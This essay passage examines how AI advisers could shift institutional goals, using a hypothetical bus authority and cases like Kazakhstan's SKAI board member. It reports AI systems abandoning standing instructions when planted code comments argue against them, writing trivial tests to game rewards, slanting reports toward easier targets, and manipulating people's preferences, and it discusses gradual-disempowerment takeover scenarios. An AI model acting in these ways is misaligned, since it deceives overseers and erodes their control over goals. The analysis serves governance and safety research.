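| Potential for distorted value judgements | What the conversation looks like | How often |
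|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

People nearly always asked for these judgements, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed the answers. The AI most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner toxic. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at 8 percent or more. It was about 3 percent for legal and government subjects and 1.2 percent for business and finance.

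These rates reflect how people use AI more than how often it harms them. A board member who asks an AI adviser what the authority should care about would count as a mild case, and one who does so before every vote might count as a moderate one. An institution that uses AI to advise on its goals is therefore choosing to have more of these conversations. The useful distinction is how the AI responds. In the study's lowest category, it helps users clarify their own values and offers several points of view.

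Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. For example, one user sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". They detected no cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognized the change and mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person whose values had drifted would be the least likely to do that.

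A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations shows how unreliable endorsement can be. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion above average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Potentially distorting conversations became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

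Authenticity is harder to apply as a standard to an institution than to a person. The study assumes that each person has values to discover and be true to. If Lindblom and March were right, a board may still be forming its goals while it talks to the adviser, so there may be no settled goals for the adviser to distort. The board's mandate and past votes don't fully describe what it wants, but a later reader can compare the new goals with them.

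### Coding agents that stopped following instructions

An adviser can also lose track of the goals it was told to serve. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write software. Each agent had a standing instruction that put one value ahead of another, such as a rule to pass on complete, non-anonymized customer records because the company needed the data. It then did 12 tasks in which it could follow or break its instruction.

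In half of the experiments, the researchers also put comments in the code that argued against the rule. Some read like a tip from a colleague, and others like a notice from the legal department. The researchers ran each experiment in both directions, so an agent told to favour privacy saw arguments for using the data, and vice versa. They did the same for security against convenience and security against efficiency, and ran each experiment ten times with each of three models.

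The models broke their instructions more readily for some values than for others. When GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency first and the comments argued for security, it broke its instructions more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It followed its instructions when they favoured security. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its instructions without pressure, but did so when the comments appealed to privacy, or to security over convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 moved the other way on privacy, giving it up when the comments stressed how useful the data was.

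Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values more strongly than others, and are more likely to abandon instructions that oppose the stronger ones. The models' training did not change during the experiment, so their underlying values presumably stayed the same. The models' conduct drifted from the goal they had been given towards those values.

A good employee would do some of this. One rule told the agents to write passwords into the program, which is bad practice, and the sternest comments described a legal ban on what the instructions required. A conscientious programmer who read such a comment would stop, but would also ask a manager which order was in force. The researchers acknowledge that the study is small and the choices are somewhat artificial. All three pairs of values also involve safety, so it is unknown whether a model would drift in the same way over public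 transport.

A similar shift in advice about bus service would be harder to detect. The researchers could search the code for the line that showed whether an agent had anonymized the records, but a recommendation has no such line. Suppose the board adopts the 60–40 split between ridership and coverage and asks an agent to prepare ten years of plans on that basis. The agent's training has given it a strong concern for disadvantaged people, and its files include hundreds of letters from the outlying districts. By the sixth plan the split might be 50–50, with a sensible reason for each change along the way.

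Some members might prefer the new split, but the board did not choose it. Anyone who understood the agent's leanings could also exploit them by adding letters to the files. A test on the first day would not catch the shift, because the agents in the study often followed their instructions at first. The authority would have to calculate the split in every plan, and it could occasionally give the agent the opposite instructions to see whether it follows them equally well.

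### From one person to a board

All of these experiments tested individuals, or agents working alone. A board's priorities might shift less than an individual's, because members could correct each other in discussion, particularly if some of them have not used the system. But a vote can also magnify a small shift when everyone moves in the same direction.

Suppose each of the board's seven members is equally likely to vote for either network, independently of the others. The concentrated network then has a 50 percent chance of winning. If a conversation with an AI system raises each member's probability of voting for it to 60 percent, its chance of a majority rises to

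$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{7-k} \approx 0.71$$

A ten-point shift in each person has become a 21-point shift in the outcome. If the conversations had pushed members in opposite directions, much of the effect would have cancelled out. Giving each member a different company's model might not produce opposing shifts, because all three models in the experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai moved people in nearly the same direction.

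The closest evidence on groups is the experiment by Parisi and colleagues, in which AI facilitators shifted how people split money among charities. The discussions lasted five minutes, so the experiment doesn't show that such a change would persist until a permanent board's next meeting.

Research on workplaces also suggests some plausible ways that AI advice could gradually change what institutions value. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews studies from fields including health care, journalism and defence. It describes "false convergence", in which a team accepts a flawed conclusion too early because an AI system has expressed it fluently, and "epistemic drift", in which workers gradually lose confidence in their own expertise. Both problems concern judgement and skill, and an institution could suffer both without changing its goals. But a planner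 who no longer trusts her own judgement about what the buses are for is less likely to object when the goals begin to change.

### Institutions that stop needing people

An institution's goals could also change without an adviser persuading anybody. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled labour has a reason to educate them and give them a say. If AI does the work and the state gets its taxes from AI companies, that reason disappears.

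The need for people's work is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has depended on it. At the bus authority, a driver ordered to pass a crowded stop can refuse, call a reporter or go on strike, so managers have to choose goals that drivers are willing to serve. If software drives the buses, it will pass the stop. The authority then loses one of the things that kept its goals close to the passengers' interests, even though no board member has changed her mind and no AI system has recommended anything.

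Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. Companies that keep people in charge of every important decision will be slower and more expensive than those that don't. Once companies expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. The companies that profit can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Because the economy may grow quickly throughout, people might not see that their influence is shrinking. In the worst case, they argue, humanity would permanently lose the ability to direct its future.

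This is an argument about incentives, and no experiment has tested the whole chain. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, suggest an intermediate step that researchers could look for. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working without AI. If the mixed teams win because they are faster, but their work expresses values their human members would not have chosen, an institution's output could drift even if people still hold every position.

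*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, praises its point about culture. Ideas that made people unable to work have tended to die out with the societies that adopted them, but that limit would no longer apply if AI did the work.

A common objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it. In these scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, although people have often organized against new technologies or redirected them. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on their expectations as well as on past events.

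Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that people would have to resist in several places at once. A government that tried to protect jobs, for example, would face pressure from companies and from a culture those companies had helped shape. This would make resistance harder, but they don't show that it would fail. Jedlička, in turn, gives a reason to expect resistance but not to expect it to succeed.

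Cases from individual institutions suggest that whether people can stop a change depends on whether they can see it. Boston's parents defeated the new school timetable, which they could look up, but the patients whom the hospital's software ranked too low had no such information. Gradual drift in an institution's goals seems similarly hard to see unless somebody publishes the changes.

Another objection is that the people who run institutions want to keep their power. Shareholders and ministers could ask an AI system whether a proposed change would weaken their control, and reject it if so. On this view, AI advice about goals protects against drift. But this works only if leaders ask the question and the system serves them, not just the organization's growth. Formal control can also outlast real control, as in Britain, which still collects its taxes in the king's name though he doesn't decide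 what they are. Defenders of the objection can answer that kings knew they were losing that power, because Parliament took much of it from them in a civil war and a revolution.

The disagreement depends largely on whether an institution that stops to think about its goals will lose to one that doesn't, which varies by institution. The bus authority has no rival that could take its passengers within a month, so it can let a proposal wait until the next board meeting. A trading firm whose competitors revise their strategies every hour may not be able to wait that long.

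## When the same system sets a goal and is scored on it

The advisers in these experiments earned nothing from the goals people chose. Suppose instead that the bus authority buys one system that helps the board choose next year's target, then runs the buses and is scored on how well it meets that target. The system would have a conflict of interest, just as an employee would if she helped set the target for her own bonus.

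As an illustration, suppose the board is equally likely to choose target A, on which the system would score 0.9, or target B, on which it would score 0.5. Passengers would be equally well served under either. If the system presents the two targets fairly, its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

Now suppose its report puts A first and calls B "experimental", which makes the board 90 percent likely to choose A:

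$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

The expected score rises by 0.16, though the service is no better.

This can happen without ill intent if optimization covers both steps. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and training strengthens those that earn higher scores. If the year-end score is used to train the system's report writing as well as its dispatching, training will strengthen reports that lead to A. A vendor could get the same effect without training by trying 20 versions of the report on its customers and keeping the version whose customers had the best results. The conflict doesn't arise if the score never affects how anyone trains or selects the system and the system doesn't plan its advice around the score.

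A shift from 50 to 90 percent is larger than a board should expect from one report, but framing does change choices. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. In the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers deliberately influenced people's answers by showing them extra information, or training them beforehand, so that the preferences they stated would fit the formula a learning algorithm assumes.

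### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn their objective while pursuing it, as the machines in assistance games do. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask recommends. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, but medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. A child who knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor" can choose the easier career by choosing which parent to ask first.

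To state this formally, let *h* be the complete record of what a system did and observed, and let *R* be a reward function, the usual name for an objective function in reinforcement learning. A learning process *ρ* gives the probability that the system ends up with *R* after the record *h*. Averaging over the possible reward functions gives

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

A policy *π* is the system's rule for choosing actions, and *ξ* is the set of probabilities it starts with for the possible environments. The process is unriggable if, from every partial record *h*ₘ, the sum

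$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy. In other words, nothing the system does can change, on average, the objective it will end up with. Otherwise the process is riggable. The bus board's process is riggable because a fair report gives ½*R*_A + ½*R*_B, while the slanted one gives 0.9*R*_A + 0.1*R*_B.

A process is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts that the system can discover but can't alter. Formally, there must be a fixed rule *η* that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment *μ*, such that for every *R* and *h*

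$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The record then matters only as evidence about which environment the system is in. For instance, if the two parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either one.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask, so they can't rig the result. But when the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on whom they ask. For any unriggable process, someone could construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every record, provided they may enlarge the set of possible environments. The two processes then lead to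 the same best behaviour. But the constructed process may use reward functions that nobody intended. In the career example, when both parents say "banker", its reward function is one and a half times the banker's objective minus half the doctor's.

An unriggable process can therefore still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system can first swap the rewards so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The bus authority could have the same problem if the board wanted to improve service in the worse-served of two districts and let the system run the survey that identifies it. The system could word the questions so that the answers come out reversed, and its target would then be for the district that already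 has good service, even though each district would still be the target half the time.

Riggable processes can also lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child now loses one point for asking the mother, whatever the career. The child will still ask her, because 9 points as a banker beat 1 as a doctor, even though asking her is worse by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a loss, and that a process is riggable exactly when some consistent replacement of its reward functions would make the best policy accept one.

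In a simulation, a riggable system also avoided asking questions. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the system gave each career equal weight until it asked. It collected the money without asking, which scored 4.9 on its own mixed objective and −0.1 on the doctor objective. It could have scored 0.9 on the doctor objective. A system that could predict that the bus board would choose B might similarly leave the choice of target off the agenda.

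### Language models that set their own tests

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced the conflict in a language model. The model read a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution, and then wrote code that had to pass those tests. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, but nobody scored whether the tests covered the whole problem.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. If the task were to recognize prime numbers, for example, it could test only 3, 5 and 7, and a program that always answered "yes" would pass. The model's score rose during training, but its code did badly on high-quality tests it had not written. A reviewer who checked the model's tests one at a time would have found no errors, because each test was correct, just as each target in a bus report might be reasonable.

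*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less severe version. The model wrote a checklist for each request and then an answer. The researchers compared rewards for meeting the model's own checklist, for meeting one from an outside dataset, and for meeting both. They measured how good the checklists were by having another model use them to judge answers.

| What earned the reward | Average score on following instructions | Accuracy of a judge using the model's checklists |
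|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before reinforcement learning) | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Meeting its own checklist | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Meeting the outside checklist | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Meeting both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

The model rewarded according to its own checklists got better at the work, but its checklists became worse standards for judging work. An institution could likewise see good results and have no reason to suspect that its goals were getting worse. Because the model could have written just a few trivial criteria, Yu and colleagues gave it an extra reward that was highest for ten criteria and fell to zero at five or fifteen. Without this safeguard, the checklists might have declined more steeply. The tasks also had fairly clear requirements, such as a word limit, which an institution's goals often lack.

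### Past, present and future preferences

The two-target example assumes that the board's wishes stay the same and only its choice changes. But advice can also change what members value, at least for a while, and then it is unclear which of their preferences the system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step *t*, a person judges events by a reward function that depends on their state *θ*ₜ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions affect both the world and the person's next state, so they can change the reward function.

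Most training methods add up rewards without specifying which state they come from. If *x*ₜ stands for what happens at step *t* and *H* is the number of steps, the main choices are:

| Preferences that count | What the system maximizes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Present, as they are at each step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t)$ | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Past, as they were at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t)$ | People may be held to views they have outgrown |
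| Future, as they are at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(x_t)$ | Objections along the way don't count |

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees scores −100, because he still dislikes it, and each later one scores 100. After three, the total is 100, so a system that serves his present preferences and plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a believer. A system that serves his future preferences will do so even if it plans only one step ahead, because Bob, once converted, also approves of the first step.

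A system that served past preferences would protect Bob if he started as a sceptic, but it would try to restore his belief if he started as a believer and later began to doubt. Such a system could also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

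The bus authority could have each of these problems. A system that served the board's present preferences could raise its score by getting members to care about punctuality, which is easy to deliver. One that served past preferences would keep to this year's priorities after an election replaced half the board. One that served future preferences would judge its campaign to change members' minds by the opinions the campaign produced.

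Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It rules out slow persuasion, but a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust that users will lose. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction when judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. For a bus board whose members might come to care only about one district, it would rule out moving any service away from that district.

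An institution has one advantage over Bob, because its rules can determine which preferences count. The target from the last valid vote stands until the next one, whatever the members privately think in between. This settles what the executor should pursue this year, but it doesn't stop a system from trying to influence the next vote.

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One limit they propose is endorsement on reflection, but they would measure it by the preferences people have at the end, so it has the same weakness as serving future preferences. A more useful part of their framework for a board separates what a system does from how it presents information and frames options, and leaves the presentation to designers and institutions. For instance, the authority could fix the report's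 layout and let the system fill in only the figures. Kanwal and Tran describe the framework as a sketch and have not tested it.

### Separate systems for advice and execution

The authority could use one system to advise on targets and another to pursue them. This removes the incentive to favour A only if the executor's score never affects the adviser. If one vendor trains both on customers' year-end results, or selects its advisers by those results, the two systems work as a single optimizer.

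An adviser with no stake in the score may still prefer easy goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Players chose freely among six potions, some needing two ingredients and others four, and learned only whether each attempt had worked. People chose the two-ingredient potions 61 percent of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose them more often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them about as often as people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 also succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on a surprise test of all six recipes, because they kept repeating what already worked. These models are more than a year old, and brewing potions is very different from planning buses, but the result suggests that a board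 should check for this tendency even in an adviser with no stake in the score.

Having one system set the targets and another pursue them also doesn't make the targets complete. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that language models asked only to write criteria for other systems leave out essential points. In one case, the criteria checked whether an answer named the right capital but missed another factual error, so the answer received full marks.

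A further objection is that two copies of one model share the same biases, and models from different companies may not differ enough either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those built by different companies. Models used as judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities improved.

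In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. To see what this could mean for the authority, suppose an adviser and a checker each have a 20 percent chance of overlooking night-shift workers. If *p* is that chance and *r* is the correlation between their oversights, both will overlook them with probability

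$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

That is 4 percent if the two are independent, about 7 percent at a correlation of 0.2, and about 16 percent at 0.77. At 0.77, the second model would catch only about a fifth of the first one's omissions. The comparison is rough because forecasting errors differ from missed objectives, but it suggests that the authority would gain more from having a person check the adviser than from buying a second model.

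### Advice that earns no reward from the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues tested a remedy in their coding experiment. They rewarded each step separately, without counting anything that happened later. To keep the model from becoming short-sighted, an overseer added a reward for how useful the step was likely to be:

$$r = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on actual outcomes. The model no longer gained anything by writing easy tests for itself to pass later. It scored lower on the measure it was trained on, but did much better on tests it had not written. The method worked fairly well even when the overseer's predictions were noisy. When approval depended on actual outcomes, the model could again gain by writing itself easy tests.

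For the bus authority, this would mean grading the report on targets when it arrives and not changing the grade when the year's results come in. That goes against the normal practice of judging advisers by results. Even a bonus for accurate forecasts would give the adviser a reason to favour targets whose results are easy to predict.

An adviser trained with this method can also earn approval by flattering or misleading the overseer, and it won't learn to recommend a good plan whose merits the overseer can't see. Because of this loss of performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

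### Targets that people fix beforehand

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate the case for fixing a target early. A system told to maximize the reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its objective, but one told to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. The bus board could vote on a target before the executor starts work, much as Britain's Treasury sets the inflation target for the Bank of England.

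Boards leave things out of their targets and need to correct them later. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the system is running will "almost certainly be riggable". Yet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose this kind of modification as the remedy for incomplete objectives. A board therefore can't be fully protected from rigging and also fully free to correct its mistakes.

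As a compromise, a third version of the envelope has the system maximize the reward that people would have written if they had never switched it on. The system can still write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what people would otherwise have written. Nobody can observe that directly, but the board could approximate it by having members write down their preferred targets before they read any advice. It could also revise the target only on fixed dates, using figures that the executor did not produce. The executor would still have some influence, because its service cuts would affect even an accurate count of riders.

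Strict separation also discards what the executor learns. After a year of running buses, the executor may have records showing that a drawbridge makes one route late every afternoon, or that a small change would let 2,000 more people reach the hospital. A board that ignored these records could set an impossible target or miss a good one. The results from Yu and colleagues also support using what the executor learns, since the model did best when its reward came from both its own checklist and an outside one.

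The authority can use this knowledge without letting the executor argue for a target. The executor could report the same facts about every candidate, including the score it expects, in a layout and order that the board has fixed. The authority could also grade the executor on how far its score exceeds what a competent operator would get on the chosen target. In the two-target example, if those baselines are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the executor's expected margin is zero whichever target the board chooses, so it gains nothing by slanting the report. The baselines would have to come from another source, such as the records of similar cities, because an executor that supplied its own could raise its margin by forecasting low scores.

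## Who has authority to set goals, and what rules bind AI advisers

A fixed report layout and an outside baseline help only if the bus authority's board is the right body to choose the target. Under premise 2 of the argument for restriction, only people who have authority over the institution and are accountable for it should make that choice. According to the second half of premise (c), AI can help them without taking over their authority. Both claims depend on what authority consists of.

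### What gives somebody the right to set a goal

Suppose the board votes to end all bus service at 9 p.m. A hospital cleaner who works nights can first ask whether the board had the authority to do this. It did, because the city council gave it a mandate to run the buses. If an engineer at the software vendor ended service at the same hour by changing a default setting, he would be acting without that authority, though he might know more about buses than the board does.

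She can also ask the board why. If it answers that the late buses run nearly empty, she can count the passengers and come back with the figures. She may also be able to get the decision changed, since the council can replace the board's members, voters can replace the council, and a court can overturn a decision the board had no power to make.

An AI system could meet some of these conditions. The council could give it a mandate by resolution, and a language model could write out its reasons more clearly than most boards do. But those reasons may not describe what produced the recommendation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People also misreport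 their motives, and the cleaner can contest a stated reason whether or not it was the real one, so an AI system differs from a board in degree here, not in kind.

A bigger obstacle is that software cannot be held accountable as a person can. The threat of dismissal gives a board member a reason to take care, and a lawsuit can compensate people the member has harmed. A council can switch off an AI system more easily than it can dismiss a board member, but the system has no job or money to lose, so somebody else has to answer for it. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong advice about fares that its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

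An institution can also make the wrong person answerable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. A board member who has ten minutes to approve a 300-page plan would be in that position. She would answer for the goal without having chosen it, but premise 2 requires both.

The best counterexample to premise 2 is a rule that runs automatically. Since 1975, a formula has raised American Social Security benefits in line with consumer prices, without an annual vote in Congress. People accept the formula even though it can't be held accountable. But Congress chose it and can repeal it, and anybody can work out what it will do. Premise 2 therefore lets people delegate judgements, as long as they understand what they have delegated and can take it back. A language model that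 reset the bus authority's split between busy streets and outlying districts every quarter would be harder to defend on these grounds, because the board could not calculate beforehand what it was agreeing to.

### SKAI and the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna is the state fund that controls Kazakhstan's national railway and many of the country's largest oil, gas and uranium companies. In October 2025 the fund introduced SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model, as a digital independent member of its board "with voting rights" (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that SKAI could vote on strategic and financial matters. On the face of it, this gave an AI system a share in setting the goals of a very large institution.

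SKAI's share would have been small. A presidential aide had just left the board, leaving six people. The board decides by simple majority, so if everyone voted, SKAI's vote could settle a question only when the six people split three to three.

Later documents describe SKAI's role more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* calls it a new tool for transparency and better governance. The fund's *Board of Directors*, in its sustainability report, lists eight board members and four independent directors, and all four independent directors are human. In 2026 the fund's railway company drafted a document for a Hong Kong share listing. Its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" and does not mention a vote.

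Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election, but not how it voted. Only five of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were in person, so at least one of SKAI's six must have been held by sending in ballots, and someone presumably had to fill in SKAI's ballot.

Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to be directors and forbids directors to delegate their work. Asked about this, the fund cited a separate law under which the government, as sole shareholder, elects the board. Ospanov replies that this law settles who elects directors but not who is eligible. Leaving aside whether the appointment was lawful, he asks whether anyone could challenge decisions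 that SKAI took part in. He suggests investors consider asking for written promises of compensation in case a court strikes down such a decision.

The best evidence of what SKAI does comes from its first meeting, which the prime minister's office described in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI supplied figures showing that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75 percent in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, while the number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497. After the meeting, the fund's managers received instructions to support domestic producers more, which was already government policy. The published account doesn't mention anyone asking whether this meant spending more money or helping more firms, which is a question about the objective.

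The fund's goals come mainly from elsewhere. The government approves its strategy and can dismiss its directors, and the current development plan, for 2023 to 2032, follows the president's instructions. The committee that reviews the fund's performance indicators had three members in 2025, all human. These documents don't attribute any change of goal to SKAI. It seems to be an adviser, and often just a source of figures, although its title implies that it sets goals.

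SKAI could still influence goals indirectly. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news agency Fergana that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn the wording. Whoever writes the prompts could influence the board without having a seat on it. It is also hard to tell who has a conflict of interest. A director with a conflict cannot vote, but SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. If the board votes on Kazakhtelecom's budget, the engineers who maintain SKAI may have the conflict, though they are not directors.

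SKAI also works from the board's decisions since 2008, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* lists continuity among the benefits. Continuity is valuable only if the past decisions were good. Smolina's *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" in December 2026 and alleged widespread corruption going back to earlier managements. Advice based on the board's past decisions could preserve the practices he wants to end.

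The same events show what accountability involves. In November 2026 the authorities detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and on 1 December he was replaced. The suspicion is unproven, but investigators can question a person and a court can try him. The fund's managers are also due to have their performance assessed by the end of March 2027. According to Smolina, the president wants the fund's companies to be more commercial while giving them new social and infrastructure duties, a problem that a new chief executive can't solve alone. SKAI could estimate what each duty costs, but only the government can decide how much profit to give up for it.

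The fund is extending its AI assistants to the companies it owns, and wants up to 70 percent of decisions to be made with AI support within two years. That target measures how often people use AI, so the fund could reach it without making better decisions.

### Cabinet advisers in the Gulf and a minister in Albania

On 2 September 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approved an AI system whose title, Cabinet AI Adviser, is closer to its job. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the system's 32 specialized assistants will analyse policies, laws and strategies, assess their likely effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the goal was a more efficient government with faster and more accurate decisions.

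People set that goal before the system started work, and the announcement gives no example of an objective that the system changed. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a national ecotourism policy, but Al Amir doesn't link the policy to the AI adviser. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest emirate, first used an agentic AI platform that month, but this doesn't show that the council's priorities have changed.

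The UAE's system will also follow up on decisions and how departments carry them out. If it recommends a policy and then reports on its progress, it has some of the conflict of interest that comes from combining advice with execution. Outsiders may find this hard to check. Voters don't choose the UAE's ministers, who answer to the country's rulers, so people who want to contest a policy depend heavily on published reasons, which the system doesn't provide if only ministers can see its recommendations.

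Albania gave an AI system the most senior title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's public services website, as minister for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. But the president's decree had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal authority stayed with a person.

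The objective also came from Rama. A system that awards contracts by published criteria is an executor, whatever its title. It would move towards being a setter if it also chose the criteria, for instance by deciding how much extra the state should pay for a bridge that lasts ten years longer. Diella's best-documented work is the much simpler task of helping people get official documents online.

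Fergana recalls that a Hong Kong investment firm gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments in 2014, while Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed an AI system to its board in 2024 as a non-voting observer. An AI observer can give a board the same analysis as one with a vote, without raising doubts about whose votes count.

### What the law allows institutions to hand over

American public law leaves agencies fairly free to use algorithms. Congress may give an agency power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a test the Supreme Court set out in 1928. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies can use machine learning within this limit. Officials must state an algorithm's objective mathematically before it can run, which is a more exact instruction than most laws contain. Courts have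 also distrusted delegation to private businesses because they may use public power for their own benefit, but Coglianese and Lehr argued that an algorithm has no interests of its own.

Their argument defends executors well, but only because people specify the objective, so it does not support a system that chooses the objective itself. It also fits language models less well than the systems they had in mind, because a language model will start work on a vague request without a mathematical objective. The reply about interests is also weaker if a developer trains one system both to recommend targets and to score well on them.

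An AI system may advise a company's board in Delaware or Britain, but it may not be a director. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person and lets companies fill other seats, but software doesn't qualify because, unlike a company, it can't own property or be sued.

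The natural-person rule guarantees that there is somebody to sue, but she may not have thought about the decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a Delaware court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement. A year later, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did.

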